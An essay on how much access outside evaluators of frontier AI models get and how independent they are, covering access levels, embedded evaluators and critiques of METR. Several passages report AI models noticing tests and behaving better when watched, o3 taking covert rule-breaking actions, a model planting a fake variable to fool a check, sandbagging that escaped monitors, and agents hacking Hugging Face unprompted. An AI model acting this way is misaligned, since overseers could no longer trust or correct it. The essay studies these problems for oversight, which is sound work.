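# Depth of Access and Independence in the Outside Evaluation of AI Models

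## What outside evaluators can see and what makes them independent

Outside evaluation of AI models means testing by people who do not work for the company that built the model. They examine what the model can do, how it behaves, and whether its safeguards work. Companies test their own models too, but they have a product to sell, so governments and customers want a second opinion. Much outside evaluation concerns frontier models, the most capable at a given time, and severe dangers such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks.

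The conclusions an outside test can support depend on how much the testers can see. The credibility of the result also depends on how free they were to choose what to examine and to report what they found. Deep access and this freedom are hard to combine. Some people in the field consider deep access indispensable, others think that access on the company's terms compromises the findings, and others hope that good contracts can secure both.

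A researcher can test a company's model by opening a paid account for its API (application programming interface), the channel through which software sends text to a model and gets text back. The researcher has to accept only the terms that apply to every customer, and can publish the same day. But the researcher can test only the finished product, with its filters on, and can't see its inner workings. In October 2026, six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, were working in the offices of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Anthropic had given them equipment, workspace and internal tools, as EconoTimes reported in *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). They can examine systems that no customer sees, but they are there at Anthropic's invitation, and the company kept the authority to require redactions of certain sensitive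 findings.

### What there is to look at

Nearly everything a language model has learned is in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own machines without the company's filters, alter it, or train it further. Activations are the intermediate numbers the model computes for each input. A tester who can read them can build a probe, a small classifier that learns which pattern of activations goes with a behavior such as lying. A tester who can also overwrite them can push the model towards or away from that pattern and see how its answers change. Gradients measure how much an output would shift if a number inside the model, or part of the input, changed slightly. A tester with gradients can calculate which change to a prompt is most likely to break a safeguard, while a customer would have to guess.

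A checkpoint is a saved copy of the model from one point in its training. Testers can compare checkpoints to find when a behaviour first appeared and whether it was there before the company's safety training began. Fine-tuning is extra training on a chosen set of examples. Testers use it to stop a model from refusing requests, or to train it on a dangerous task, because the danger lies in what the model could do for a determined user, which refusals hide.

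Many current models also write out their reasoning before they answer. Public products often hide this chain of thought or show only a summary. The raw text helps a tester judge whether a model that fails to solve a problem is unable to solve it or is holding back. For the same reason, testers ask for reduced-mitigation models, from which the developer has removed some or all of the safety training or filters. If the ordinary product gives a useless answer about a pathogen, the tester cannot be sure whether the model lacks the knowledge or the safety training or filters suppressed it.

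### Kinds and levels of access

Evaluators with black-box access can only send inputs to a model and read its outputs, as an API customer can. Grey-box access adds some internal information or control, such as the model's raw reasoning, limited fine-tuning, or the probabilities the model assigned to each token (a word or piece of a word) when generating text.

Token probabilities let a tester measure how likely a rare answer is without waiting for the model to produce it. Suppose a model gives one specific dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts. A tester who samples 1,000 answers will miss it about nine times in ten, since 0.9999^1,000 is roughly 0.90. A tester who can see the log-probabilities (the logarithms of the token probabilities) can feed the model the dangerous answer and add up the values for its tokens to find how likely it was, all in a single pass. This works only for wordings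 the tester has thought of, so testers still need to sample.

White-box access lets an evaluator inspect the model's weights and activations, alter the model and retrain it. Outside-the-box access covers everything around the model, including training data, code, internal test results, logs, documents, and staff who can answer questions. An evaluator can have a lot of one kind of access and little of another. For example, an evaluator might spend a month reading a company's incident logs without having access to the model's activations.

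Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) proposed the most detailed taxonomy of outside access in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. They separate access to the model, information about the model, and time. Their definitions of black-box and grey-box access differ slightly from the usual ones. They count checkpoints, raw chain of thought and "helpful-only" versions (models without harmlessness training) as black-box access, presumably because the tester still only exchanges text with the model, and their grey-box access includes viewing some activations. An evaluator with "black-box access" in their sense may therefore have far more access than a customer.

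Information, in their scheme, covers training data, the configuration in which the model will run, the company's internal evaluations, and its safety measures. Access to each can be minimal, substantial or comprehensive. For internal evaluations, minimal access can be a yes or no answer. OpenAI, for example, once attested to METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's own. Substantial access includes a description of the methods and sample sizes, and comprehensive access includes the full reports and the transcripts of attempts to make the model misbehave.

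The paper then groups all this into three access levels and matches each to a standard in the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a set of commitments that developers can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Code calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't specify exactly what that means.

| Level | Access to the model | Information (examples) | Time | Standard in the EU Code |
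|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, with checkpoints, helpful-only versions, raw chain of thought and a switch for the filters | System prompt, topics left out of training, statements about internal test results, performance of the safety filters | At least 20 business days | "Best practice" |
| AL2 | Adds fine-tuning, log-probabilities, sampling controls and the filters' responses | Adds tool configurations and a detailed account of internal test methods | At least 20 business days | "State of the art" |
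| AL3 | Adds full activations and gradients, and fine-tuning towards any objective the tester specifies | Adds the make-up of the datasets, full internal reports, filter thresholds | More than 20 business days | "More innovative" |

The outside tests of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025 gave evaluators about a week, which is too short to meet even AL1. At the other end of the scale, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box access on a closed commercial model by January 2026. They worked from public documents, so companies may have granted access that they didn't know about. They also warn against treating the dimensions as interchangeable. A backdoor (a hidden trigger that switches on bad behaviour) is very hard to find from outputs, even for someone who has read the whole training set. Similarly, a large set of internal reports is of little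 use to a team with four days to read it.

### Four parts of independence

None of this establishes whether the evaluator is independent of the company. Anthropic's definition of independence, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), requires that evaluators hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. This covers financial influence well but does not address other kinds. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) describes AEF-1, a standard for third-party evaluations that METR staff contributed to, as covering independence, access and transparency.

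Independence can be divided into four parts. The first and most familiar is money, meaning who pays the evaluator, in cash or in kind. The second is permission to work, meaning whether the company can stop the evaluation by refusing it. The third is choice of questions, which the company can narrow by deciding which systems and records to open, even when the evaluator's funding creates no conflict of interest. The fourth is publication, which ranges from complete freedom for the evaluator, to a company veto over particular facts, to a report that the company writes itself.

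Real arrangements mix these. METR says the companies it has worked with provided access and tokens, meaning model use that customers would have to buy. For its first Frontier Risk Report, in May 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it test internal models. By METR's account, the companies could approve which non-public evidence was published but had no editorial control. Later that year, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The outside groups that tested Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro in early 2024 were paid for their time and designed their own methods.

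| Evaluator | Money | Permission to work | Choice of questions | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher with an API account | Pays for every query | Ordinary customer terms | Free, within what outputs can answer | Free |
| Outside groups on Gemini 1.5 Pro, 2024 | Compensation for their time | Google selected them | Own methods, with regular check-ins with Google's teams | Google discussed results in its own technical report |
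| METR, Frontier Risk Report, 2026 | Companies have supplied access and tokens | Each company had to agree | Limited by what the companies opened | Companies approved non-public evidence, without editorial control |
| METR at Anthropic, October 2026 | Anthropic's criteria rule out equity and financial dependence | Anthropic had to agree | Limited by what Anthropic opened | Anthropic could redact non-public information |

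Every outside evaluator except the API researcher needs the developer's permission, even a government one. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is publicly funded. Yet Transformer reported in *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) that the institute could not properly test the final configuration of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before release, and that OpenAI had no obligation to listen to its findings.

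### Why depth costs independence

Anyone can buy API access, but a commercial model's weights, checkpoints and internal test results sit on the developer's systems, and outsiders can reach them only if the developer agrees. In July 2026, Axios's *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* still described safety testing as dependent on companies' voluntary work with outside evaluators. Evaluators therefore have to ask the developer for more as they move from black-box towards white-box and outside-the-box access. Open-weight models are a partial exception because anyone can download and run them, but the download does not include the company's logs or access to its staff.

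A company can refuse access partially, by offering three days, a version with the filters on, or a summary where the evaluator wanted the transcripts. It may have legitimate reasons. Charnock and colleagues point out that log-probabilities can reveal details of a model's architecture, that notes on getting past a safety filter would help attackers if they leaked, and that an evaluator who works for several developers can unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Hosting outsiders also takes staff time. Anthropic gives similar reasons for keeping some material private: malicious actors could use part of it, and other parts, such as details of computing power and training, are commercially sensitive.

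Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of these risks with non-disclosure agreements, on-site reading rooms, and interfaces that keep the weights on the developer's servers. They are probably right about security, but these safeguards also make evaluators somewhat less independent, because a non-disclosure agreement restricts what they can publish and the company decides which people and papers to allow into a reading room.

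Deeper access can also make an evaluation more independent. An evaluator who can rerun the company's tests, or see which version of the model produced a published score, no longer has to take the company's word on those points. Charnock and colleagues rightly count this as a gain in independence, because the evidence depends less on the company. But the evaluator itself is no more independent if the company can withdraw the access next time.

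### From the first pre-release tests to the pledges of September 2026

METR, then called ARC Evals, tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2 before their release in the first half of 2023. By 2024 critics were complaining that METR seemed to have had no special access since those two tests, although many people in AI safety had come to assume it had a standing arrangement with the large developers. They also complained that companies were hardly using outside evaluators before release. The clearest recent case of outside testing was at Google DeepMind, which had shared Gemini 1.5 Pro with outside groups for some weeks, giving them black-box access to a checkpoint and the ability to turn the safety filters down or off. Anthropic had said that working with METR required significant scientific and engineering support from Anthropic.

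Access widened in 2025, but unevenly. Some evaluators could read chains of thought and had more time to test. OpenAI and Anthropic gave the UK institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, several versions of their safety filters, along with documented weaknesses and design details. But Charnock and colleagues, reviewing that year, found that access to models was inconsistent, that evaluators often could not verify the information they were given, and that they had days to test when weeks would have been reasonable. The evaluator Apollo Research writes in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that, until recently, outsiders often saw only the final checkpoint, shortly before release, when a company may already have been using the model internally for months.

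METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 drew on deeper access, both to the internal models of four companies and to non-public information about how the companies monitored and controlled them. The advocacy newsletter article *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* called it likely the first assessment of its kind. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had, on their own initiative, hacked Hugging Face, a widely used repository of open-source models. In early September, Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and publicly warned that AI companies were gambling with people's lives.

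Within days, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), an essay that calls for slower progress in AI capabilities. As a first step, it proposes that every frontier company give a team of embedded evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess training processes as well as finished models. Anthropic immediately committed to doing this and asked governments to require the same of its competitors. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the evaluators would have the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams and could publish without its editorial control. Amodei cites the precedent of bank supervisors, who sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. The comparison is imperfect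 because bank supervisors answer to a regulator, while METR came in at Anthropic's invitation.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a matching pledge on 12 September. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), published at the end of that month, welcomed the promises but cautioned that they might achieve little if evaluators lacked access, resources or influence over the companies' decisions. METR's access at Anthropic had begun by 15 October. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announced agreements with four groups. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, judged that the terms fell short of what Altman had promised.

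## The case that rigorous evaluation needs deep access

The current argument for deep access goes back to Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. As far as the public knew at the time, outside auditors of the leading closed models had only sent prompts and read the answers, with short public summaries of the model as background. Some in the industry wanted to keep audits that limited. Google, lobbying on the draft EU AI Act in 2021, had claimed that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to its source code, such as input/output auditing. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. They feared that regulators would adopt existing practice as their standard, and that weak audits would give the public false confidence.

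### What queries can't establish

One prompt that makes a model misbehave is enough to show that a failure exists, but finding no failure after many prompts does not show that there is none, because testers can try only a small fraction of the possible prompts. Casper and colleagues make the more general point that, without additional assumptions, no finite number of queries to a black-box system can support a guarantee about it.

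If a tester draws 3,000 prompts at random from ordinary use and the model handles all of them safely, standard statistics gives 95% confidence that fewer than about 1 in 1,000 such prompts would cause a failure. This holds only if the model meets the same sort of prompts after release and responds to them in the same way. Attackers don't choose their prompts at random, and ordinary prompts don't contain the trigger that activates a backdoor. A developer who knows the test questions can also train the model to answer them well without fixing the underlying flaw.

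Gradient-based attack algorithms find failures that ordinary prompts miss, because they often produce gibberish that no human tester would think to type. Researchers developed several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by computing prompts on an open-source model, then finding that they also worked on the closed ones. An auditor with the weights can also disturb the model's activations directly, without searching for a prompt. Some failures are easier to trigger by changing activations, so a model that withstands this kind of attack offers more assurance than one that has only withstood prompts. In 2024, most of the evidence for this came from vision models.

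The argument for letting auditors fine-tune a model is that its refusals are easy to remove. By 2024, several teams had shown that fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples could almost entirely undo a language model's safety training. An auditor who can fine-tune therefore learns what a thief could do with stolen weights, or what a customer could do if the company sells fine-tuning as a service.

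Interpretability, the study of a model's inner workings, could provide evidence that a failure is absent. Casper and colleagues use sycophancy, a model's tendency to pander to its users, as an example. Suppose an auditor worries that a model answers differently once a user has said they are conservative or liberal. With queries alone, the auditor can only look for pandering in the model's answers, but access to activations also lets them train a classifier to tell from the model's internal state which kind of user it is talking to. If the classifier can't do this, the model probably lacks the information it would need to pander, even on prompts nobody tried.

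Most real cases are less clear-cut than this example. A capable model will almost certainly encode a political view that the user has just stated, so the classifier would detect it, and the auditor would still have to find out whether the model uses the information. A classifier can also fail because it is too weak. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that these methods are imperfect and that, when they wrote, nobody knew how to analyse a large model thoroughly.

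Documents and data mostly help auditors decide where to look. An auditor who knows what the company has already tested can concentrate on the gaps, and one who has the company's fine-tuning code can skip the weeks or months of experiments it takes to find good settings. Sometimes auditors can find a problem in the data itself. Researchers who searched widely used training datasets found hateful content and child-abuse material that others had overlooked. Internal reports also show how a company reacted to bad test results, which an auditor can't learn from the model.

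The paper's conclusion is milder than its title. It recommends that auditors disclose what access they had, and that people who want more scrutiny give auditors more access. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), which Casper co-wrote, goes much further. It recommends continuous "employee-like access" to a company's systems, staff and documents, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. It is also about auditing a company, including how it supervises the AI agents that do its own research, whereas the 2024 paper was mainly about auditing a model and how its developer made it.

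Charnock and colleagues write that evaluations before release typically need only API access to the final checkpoint. Apollo Research, which employed three of the 2024 paper's authors, disagrees about one class of risks because of a problem that has grown since 2024.

### When the model recognises the test

Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes independent audits of frontier AI, rests its case on evaluation awareness. The case concerns loss of control, meaning AI systems that operate outside anyone's control, and deception in particular. It runs roughly like this:

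1. Current models can often tell a test from real use.
2. They sometimes behave better when they take a situation for a test.
3. They don't always mention this in their written reasoning.
4. A clean result might therefore mean that the model is safe, or only that it recognised the test. Reading the chain of thought doesn't settle which.
5. To find out, an evaluator has to read the model's internal state, or change what the model takes its situation to be. Neither is possible through the public product.

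Few dispute that models can recognise tests. The developers' reports on Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Meta's Muse Spark all describe models speculating in their reasoning that they were being tested. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, by Apollo's chief executive, Hobbhahn (2025), describes models that looked for files with names like "grader.py" during tests and reasoned about what the grader wanted.

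It is harder to show that recognising a test changes a model's behaviour, since a model that mentions a test and then behaves well might have behaved well anyway. Apollo Research and OpenAI addressed this by editing the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model and measuring how often it then took covert actions, such as breaking a rule and hiding it. Removing the reasoning about being in a test raised the rate of covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%, while inserting such reasoning lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%. The starting rates differ, probably because the team removed this reasoning from transcripts that contained it and added it to transcripts that did not.

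Removing the suspicion of a test from o3's reasoning nearly doubled how often it acted covertly. Even with the suspicion present, o3 still acted covertly in nearly a fifth of cases. The experiment required reading and editing the raw chain of thought, which ordinary API customers can't do, but it did not require access to weights or activations. Strictly speaking, it is evidence for grey-box access, although Apollo uses it to argue for white-box access.

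Editing the text works only when the model writes its suspicion down. Anthropic looked for unwritten suspicion in its model Claude Mythos Preview using probes and an activation verbaliser, a second model trained to describe activations briefly in words. In simulated conversations that Anthropic uses to audit behaviour, the rate of verbalised awareness of being tested was 0.8% and the rate of unverbalised awareness was 6.5%. In one of these conversations, a simulated user showed signs of suicidal thoughts. The model responded warmly and offered crisis-line resources. Its written reasoning treated the user as a real person in distress, but the verbaliser's output described an assistant being "systematically evaluated against a rubric".

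These percentages are shares of conversational turns. *Evaluation Awareness*, an online summary of Anthropic's results, gives the rest of the breakdown:

| What Anthropic found in each turn | Share of turns |
|---|---|
| No sign of awareness | 83.0% |
| Unclear internal signs | 9.4% |
| Internal signs only | 6.5% |
| Awareness in the text only | 0.8% |
| Both | 0.3% |

Someone who read only the text would have missed about six in seven of the turns with clear signs of awareness. The internal tools that white-box access made possible also missed some. In 0.8% of turns, the model wrote that it might be in a test but the tools detected nothing, while in 0.3% both the text and the tools showed awareness. One possible reason is that Anthropic took several of its published readings just before the reply began, and suspicion can arise later.

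Anthropic also tested whether the hidden awareness mattered in an early version of the model. Its researchers recorded the model's activations on prompts in which an agent recognises a test and on similar prompts in which it doesn't. They subtracted one set from the other to get a direction associated with test awareness. They made two more directions, for sensitivity to monitoring and for behaving differently under observation, and pushed the model's activations away from each one during the audits. For comparison, they did the same with directions unrelated to testing, such as the difference between a train arriving and a train leaving.

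Suppressing awareness made the model behave moderately worse, mainly by making it cooperate more often with people who wanted to misuse it. Deception, power-seeking and self-preservation changed little, and no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for deception even with awareness suppressed. The model still misbehaved less than Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did without any such intervention. At least for this model, awareness does not seem to have hidden much of the behaviour that worries Apollo most.

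Anthropic's data support the case for deep access because nobody could have obtained the reassuring result from outside. The researchers had to read the model's activations, train tools on them and overwrite them while the model ran. An outside evaluator with an API account would have seen a well-behaved model and could not have told how much of the good behaviour depended on the model recognising the test. The data don't support Apollo's stronger conclusion that evaluators must assume that evaluation awareness is always present and materially affects every black-box result.

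The text a model produces may also become less informative. Anthropic wrote that the later Claude Mythos 5 showed significant rates of evaluation awareness and of reasoning about being graded, and that it did not always put either into words. Charnock and colleagues report that OpenAI found its model Astra could, when prompted to, deliberately underperform on evaluations in ways that escaped monitors built to detect this.

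Apollo Research therefore asks that outside evaluators have access to at least the raw chain of thought, fine-tuning, reduced-mitigation models, all relevant tools, and activations. If a company has a way to suppress a model's awareness that it is being tested, as Anthropic does, Apollo wants evaluators to be able to use it.

### Risks that come before release

A powerful AI model can do damage while it is still inside the company, so even a perfect test of the finished model comes late. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) compares the usual practice of testing models before release with crash tests for cars and choking tests for toys. Testing before sale makes sense for those products because they mainly endanger the people who use them. With an AI model, outsiders can steal the weights before release, employees can secretly misuse it, and the model itself,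 working as an agent on internal research, could sabotage that research or copy its own weights elsewhere. Theft is the hardest of these to undo, and it remains possible for as long as the company keeps the weights, even if it takes the model off its API or stops using it internally.

METR accepted that testing before release is probably necessary but argued that it isn't enough. It wanted companies to test for dangerous capabilities at least before a model goes into wide internal use. A few months later, *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) recommended that companies also test models for scheming (covertly pursuing goals their developers did not intend) before internal use.

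In 2025 this was mostly a warning about the future, but the Hugging Face attack of July 2026 began during OpenAI's internal testing, where no check on a released product could have caught it. Some weaknesses exist only in a company's own infrastructure. During a pilot assessment at Anthropic in March 2026, METR found that changing a single software setting could make the company's system mislabel the activity of its internal agents, making monitors much less likely to examine it. Charnock and colleagues use this case to argue for on-site access. Even a full copy of the model's weights would not have contained the flaw, and a replica of the company's systems would soon be out of date.

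Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) argues that outside evaluators need access to the training run as well as the finished model. According to Apollo, a scheming model escapes detection only if it chooses well when to misbehave and its developers can't follow its reasoning. Partway through training, it may not yet meet both conditions. For example, it might write out its plans in plain words and later learn to omit them or phrase them innocently. An evaluator who saw only the last checkpoint would then be unable to tell whether the model had nothing to hide or had learned to hide it.

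Checkpoints have already shown changes of this kind. During one stretch of capabilities-focused training, the rate at which o3 wrote about being evaluated rose from 2% to over 20%, according to research that Charnock and colleagues cite. If the rate had later dropped, a test of the final model could not have shown whether the model had lost this awareness or had only stopped writing about it.

The company's own repairs can cause the same confusion. Suppose its engineers notice alarming reasoning halfway through training, so they go back to an earlier checkpoint or add examples of better-looking reasoning, then continue. Each repair may be sensible, but Apollo Research points out that after enough rounds, this becomes hard to distinguish from training the model to write acceptable reasoning regardless of what it is going to do. To judge how far that has gone, an evaluator needs a record of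 what the engineers saw and changed. Inspecting the final model is no substitute, and even the full training data would not show which warning prompted each repair.

Apollo thinks scheming is probably easier to spot during training, but admits it is very uncertain. Nobody has yet seen a scheming model of the kind it describes in practice, so nobody knows how to test for one correctly, even with perfect access. Apollo proposes starting with what is easiest for developers. They can offer checkpoints over an API, and the tests can run alongside training without delaying a release. Inspections of training data would come later and start small, perhaps with the data used between two checkpoints that behave very differently, or with an old training run whose secrets have lost their value.

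### Why the company's own tests don't settle it

One serious reply is that a company could do all this itself and publish the results, as companies have done. Anthropic's own staff made the Mythos Preview measurements and published unflattering findings about the model. In one training task, the model was instructed not to use macros. It used them anyway and added an unused variable named "No_macro_used=True", apparently to fool an automated check. The model wrote nothing about graders, but the output of Anthropic's verbaliser described a trick. Apollo Research concedes that developers know far more about their own training runs than outsiders can feasibly learn. Testing in-house also lets developers keep their secrets within the company.

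Apollo first argues that developers' incentives may lead them to miss scheming. Developers look for faults that make a model less useful, and a model that schemes successfully may still be pleasant to use. Apollo's impression is that the teams responsible for a new model's behaviour are already rushed, and it doubts that they will spend long looking for a problem with no visible symptoms. An outside group can also specialise in such problems and apply what it learns at several companies, if they give it access.

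Verification is the stronger part of the answer. When a company says no checkpoint ever gamed its training, it can't publish the evidence, which consists of trade secrets. Readers have to take the company's word, even if it is honest. An outside evaluator can examine the secret material and publish only the conclusion.

A company's published figures can mislead even when the company is honest. OpenAI reported that less than 0.1% of its internal agent traffic went unmonitored, but it still missed the Hugging Face attack because its chain-of-thought monitors did not run on the cybersecurity evaluations where the attack began. Anthropic's automated alignment tests failed to flag severe misalignment in a reward-seeking model called Hacker-Opus, although the model showed a strong tendency to join in a simulated version of the same attack. Charnock and colleagues report both cases, which they know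 about because the companies disclosed them. The companies deserve credit for that, but people who read only the monitoring figure could not have known what it left out.

Apollo Research and AVERI propose access parity, a rule that outside evaluators should get access functionally equivalent to what the company's internal evaluations relied on. A company that refuses would have to show that the access is unnecessary or that an alternative works as well. A fixed list of required access would need updating as the technology changes, but this rule would not. The rule also makes it awkward for a company to call a method essential for its own safety claims but excessive for outsiders who want to check them.

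If a company never looks for a problem, though, parity with its internal access gives outsiders no means of looking for it either. Charnock and colleagues partly address this with a more generous benchmark. They propose giving evaluators the same access as staff who do similar risk assessments, or as senior alignment researchers, plus any further information the evaluators request unless the company gives a specific reason to refuse.

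How much of this an evaluator needs depends on what the company wants to claim. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that a developer should be able to make with confidence:

- Training did not reward the model for subverting its developers.
- Strong evaluations suggest that the model has no tendency to do so.
- The model never attempted it during internal use.
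- The developer would detect reasoning about subversion if it occurred.

An outsider with the finished model can begin the evaluations. Checking the claim about training requires training records, checking the claim about internal use requires the company's logs, and checking the claim about detection requires access to the monitors. The pilot that Apollo and OpenAI announced in November 2026 covers all four areas, with six people working inside the company for four months. Their access follows what *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls "scoped rules of access", which give them less than parity.

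Apollo has an interest in deeper access, since it would be one of the groups given it. That doesn't weaken its argument about verification, but it is a reason to look closely at the terms on which evaluators get access. Casper and colleagues themselves called deep access "necessary but not sufficient", and warned that the incentives of developers and auditors can still produce audits that fail the public.

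## The case that access granted by the developer compromises the findings

The case for deep access relies on an evaluator who reads a company's secrets and publishes only a conclusion. Readers then have to trust the evaluator instead of the company, which helps only if the evaluator would also have reported bad news. Critics doubt this, even without assuming that anyone lies or takes a bribe, because the company decides who gets access, what they see and whether they can return.

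This concern is older than embedded evaluators. In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) compared 13 audit systems from other fields, including company accounts, organic food and nursing homes, and drew lessons for AI. They warned about audits in which the company chooses and pays the auditor, sets the scope and the access, and has little obligation to act on the result. They concluded that such an audit may be no different in practice from the company auditing itself.

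Raji and colleagues called lack of access the most significant weakness of AI auditing, but they objected to access on the company's terms. They also raised the possibility that access matters only when the auditor is independent, and left that question to later research.

Companies choose and pay their auditors in six of the ten third-party systems in the survey, but those auditors all need accreditation from a recognised body. Anthropic picked METR itself and wrote its own criteria for independence.

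### How dependence works without bad faith

A company can end up with a lenient evaluator without intending to. It might invite back the people whose methods its staff found sensible, and staff rarely think that of methods that make their work look bad. Raji and colleagues cite studies of car inspections in which owners who could choose their inspector favoured lenient ones and were less likely to return to a station that had failed their car. Nobody has measured this effect among AI evaluators, and a company can also choose well. OpenAI selected its four assessors, and Mowshowitz, who criticised the terms, considered all four good picks.

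The company also sets the scope. HireVue, which sells software for assessing job candidates, commissioned an audit from the consultancy ORCAA. According to Raji and colleagues, the audit covered the documentation of only one of HireVue's assessments and included no independent evaluation of its data or models. HireVue handled the publicity, and anyone who wanted to read the results had to sign a non-disclosure agreement. Such an audit can be accurate and still lead the public to overestimate how much the auditor examined. Short deadlines have a similar effect on tests of frontier models.

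The company can also end the relationship. Gabriel Alfour, an adviser to the advocacy group ControlAI, writes in *Why AI Evaluation Regimes are bad* that insiders at evaluation organisations said they could not publicly criticise AI companies without losing API access. This is the most direct testimony that dependence silences people, but the insiders are anonymous and their accounts are relayed by an opponent of the whole approach. Alfour also quotes an interview in which METR's chief executive said that its work up to then had not amounted to meaningful oversight. METR had worked under a non-disclosure agreement and had no formal authorisation to alert anyone if something seemed concerning.

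Control over publication is harder to assess from outside, because a company can have it without using it. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed their review for METR or redacted any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR made only minor changes after the company's feedback, none of which altered a conclusion. This is reassuring about the editing, but it can't show whether the reviewers wrote a more cautious first draft because they knew about the veto.

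Friendship and familiarity can influence judgement even when the contract is good. Raji and colleagues cite an analysis of nearly 17,000 audits of suppliers, in which inspectors were more lenient towards firms they had inspected before. Familiarity also helps auditors understand a firm's systems. Both effects are stronger for embedded evaluators than for an inspector who visits once a year.

Alfour worries about three kinds of overlap between evaluators and AI companies. If they share a culture, they will probably test for the same things and miss the same things. If they share friends, evaluators will want their reports to look reasonable to those friends. And if they share a job market, harsh criticism could hurt an evaluator's chances of being hired later. Several readers replied that people with the right expertise are scarce, so some overlap is inevitable, and that critics should judge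 evaluators by their conduct, not by who they used to live with. This is fair when the conduct is visible, but when a report's evidence is secret, readers have little to go on besides the evaluator's ties and track record.

### The charges against METR

A few days after Amodei proposed embedding groups such as METR, Gyges (2026) applied these worries to METR in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* Gyges concludes that it is not, for reasons of independence, staffing and authority.

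Gyges questions METR's independence, citing its disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to withdraw from the audit.

The financial argument is partly that METR accepts tokens from AI companies, which Gyges values in the millions of dollars, although it refuses their cash. It also concerns METR's links to Coefficient Giving, a large funder of nonprofit work on AI. Coefficient's main funders have invested in Anthropic, and its former chief executive now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president. METR has mostly cut its ties with Coefficient, but it received $10 million from a programme at the research organisation RAND that Coefficient had funded. Gyges suspects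 that everyone expected the money to reach METR, but admits to having no proof.

The tokens matter more than this chain of grants. METR can use them only for research, so they are a poor bribe. But they make a good relationship with the company more valuable, because without them METR would have to pay for its experiments or run fewer.

Staffing is a simpler problem. METR had about 35 employees, and Gyges believes only a small fraction of them worked directly on evaluating models, while Anthropic employed thousands. On this view, even a completely independent METR could not record what Anthropic was doing, let alone check it. A small team must also rely on the company's staff to tell it where to look, which makes the scope problem worse.

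METR's lack of authority is probably the most important of the three objections, though Gyges calls it the least. Anthropic can remove METR whenever it likes, and social ties and free tokens would matter much less if METR had a legal right to stay.

The essay also accuses Amodei of lying about METR's role, and METR of complicity for not correcting the comparison with bank supervisors. The evidence doesn't establish either charge. METR had previously written, in *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, that nobody should regard its early tests of GPT-4 and Claude as audits, and that it did not claim to provide meaningful oversight.

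### Verdicts that rest on private facts

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, uses the term "evidence-laundering" for reports whose conclusions depend on facts that aren't in the reports. An evaluator launders evidence by writing that, based on private facts, the monitoring looks adequate, because readers then have to trust the evaluator's judgement as well as honesty. Reporting that a monitor missed 12 of 100 staged attacks is not laundering, even if readers can't repeat the test, because they only have to believe that the evaluator isn't lying.

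Shlegeris means the term "laundering" neutrally and plans to replace it because it sounds like an accusation. Evaluators can sometimes avoid laundering. Shlegeris says that METR's review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk involved it, but that Redwood's review of OpenAI's chain-of-thought training did not.

The clearest example came in November 2026, when METR published its assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR could share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative in reaching them. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR kept the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and to say whether its findings depended on the redacted material.

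According to METR, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. That makes the problem worse, because an evaluator's leanings have the most influence where the evidence is ambiguous. If the evidence had been public, other researchers could have argued for a different reading.

Six weeks earlier, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, had argued for a higher standard in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. She says evaluators should publish as much as possible of the evidence behind their conclusions. She thinks the science of losing control of AI is too young for evaluators to certify companies as safe. Nobody has a settled way to measure whether a powerful system might try to undermine human control, and companies' safety claims are mostly too vague for anyone to verify or refute. She wants evaluators to act more like scientists, forming hypotheses about risk and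 producing evidence that others can examine.

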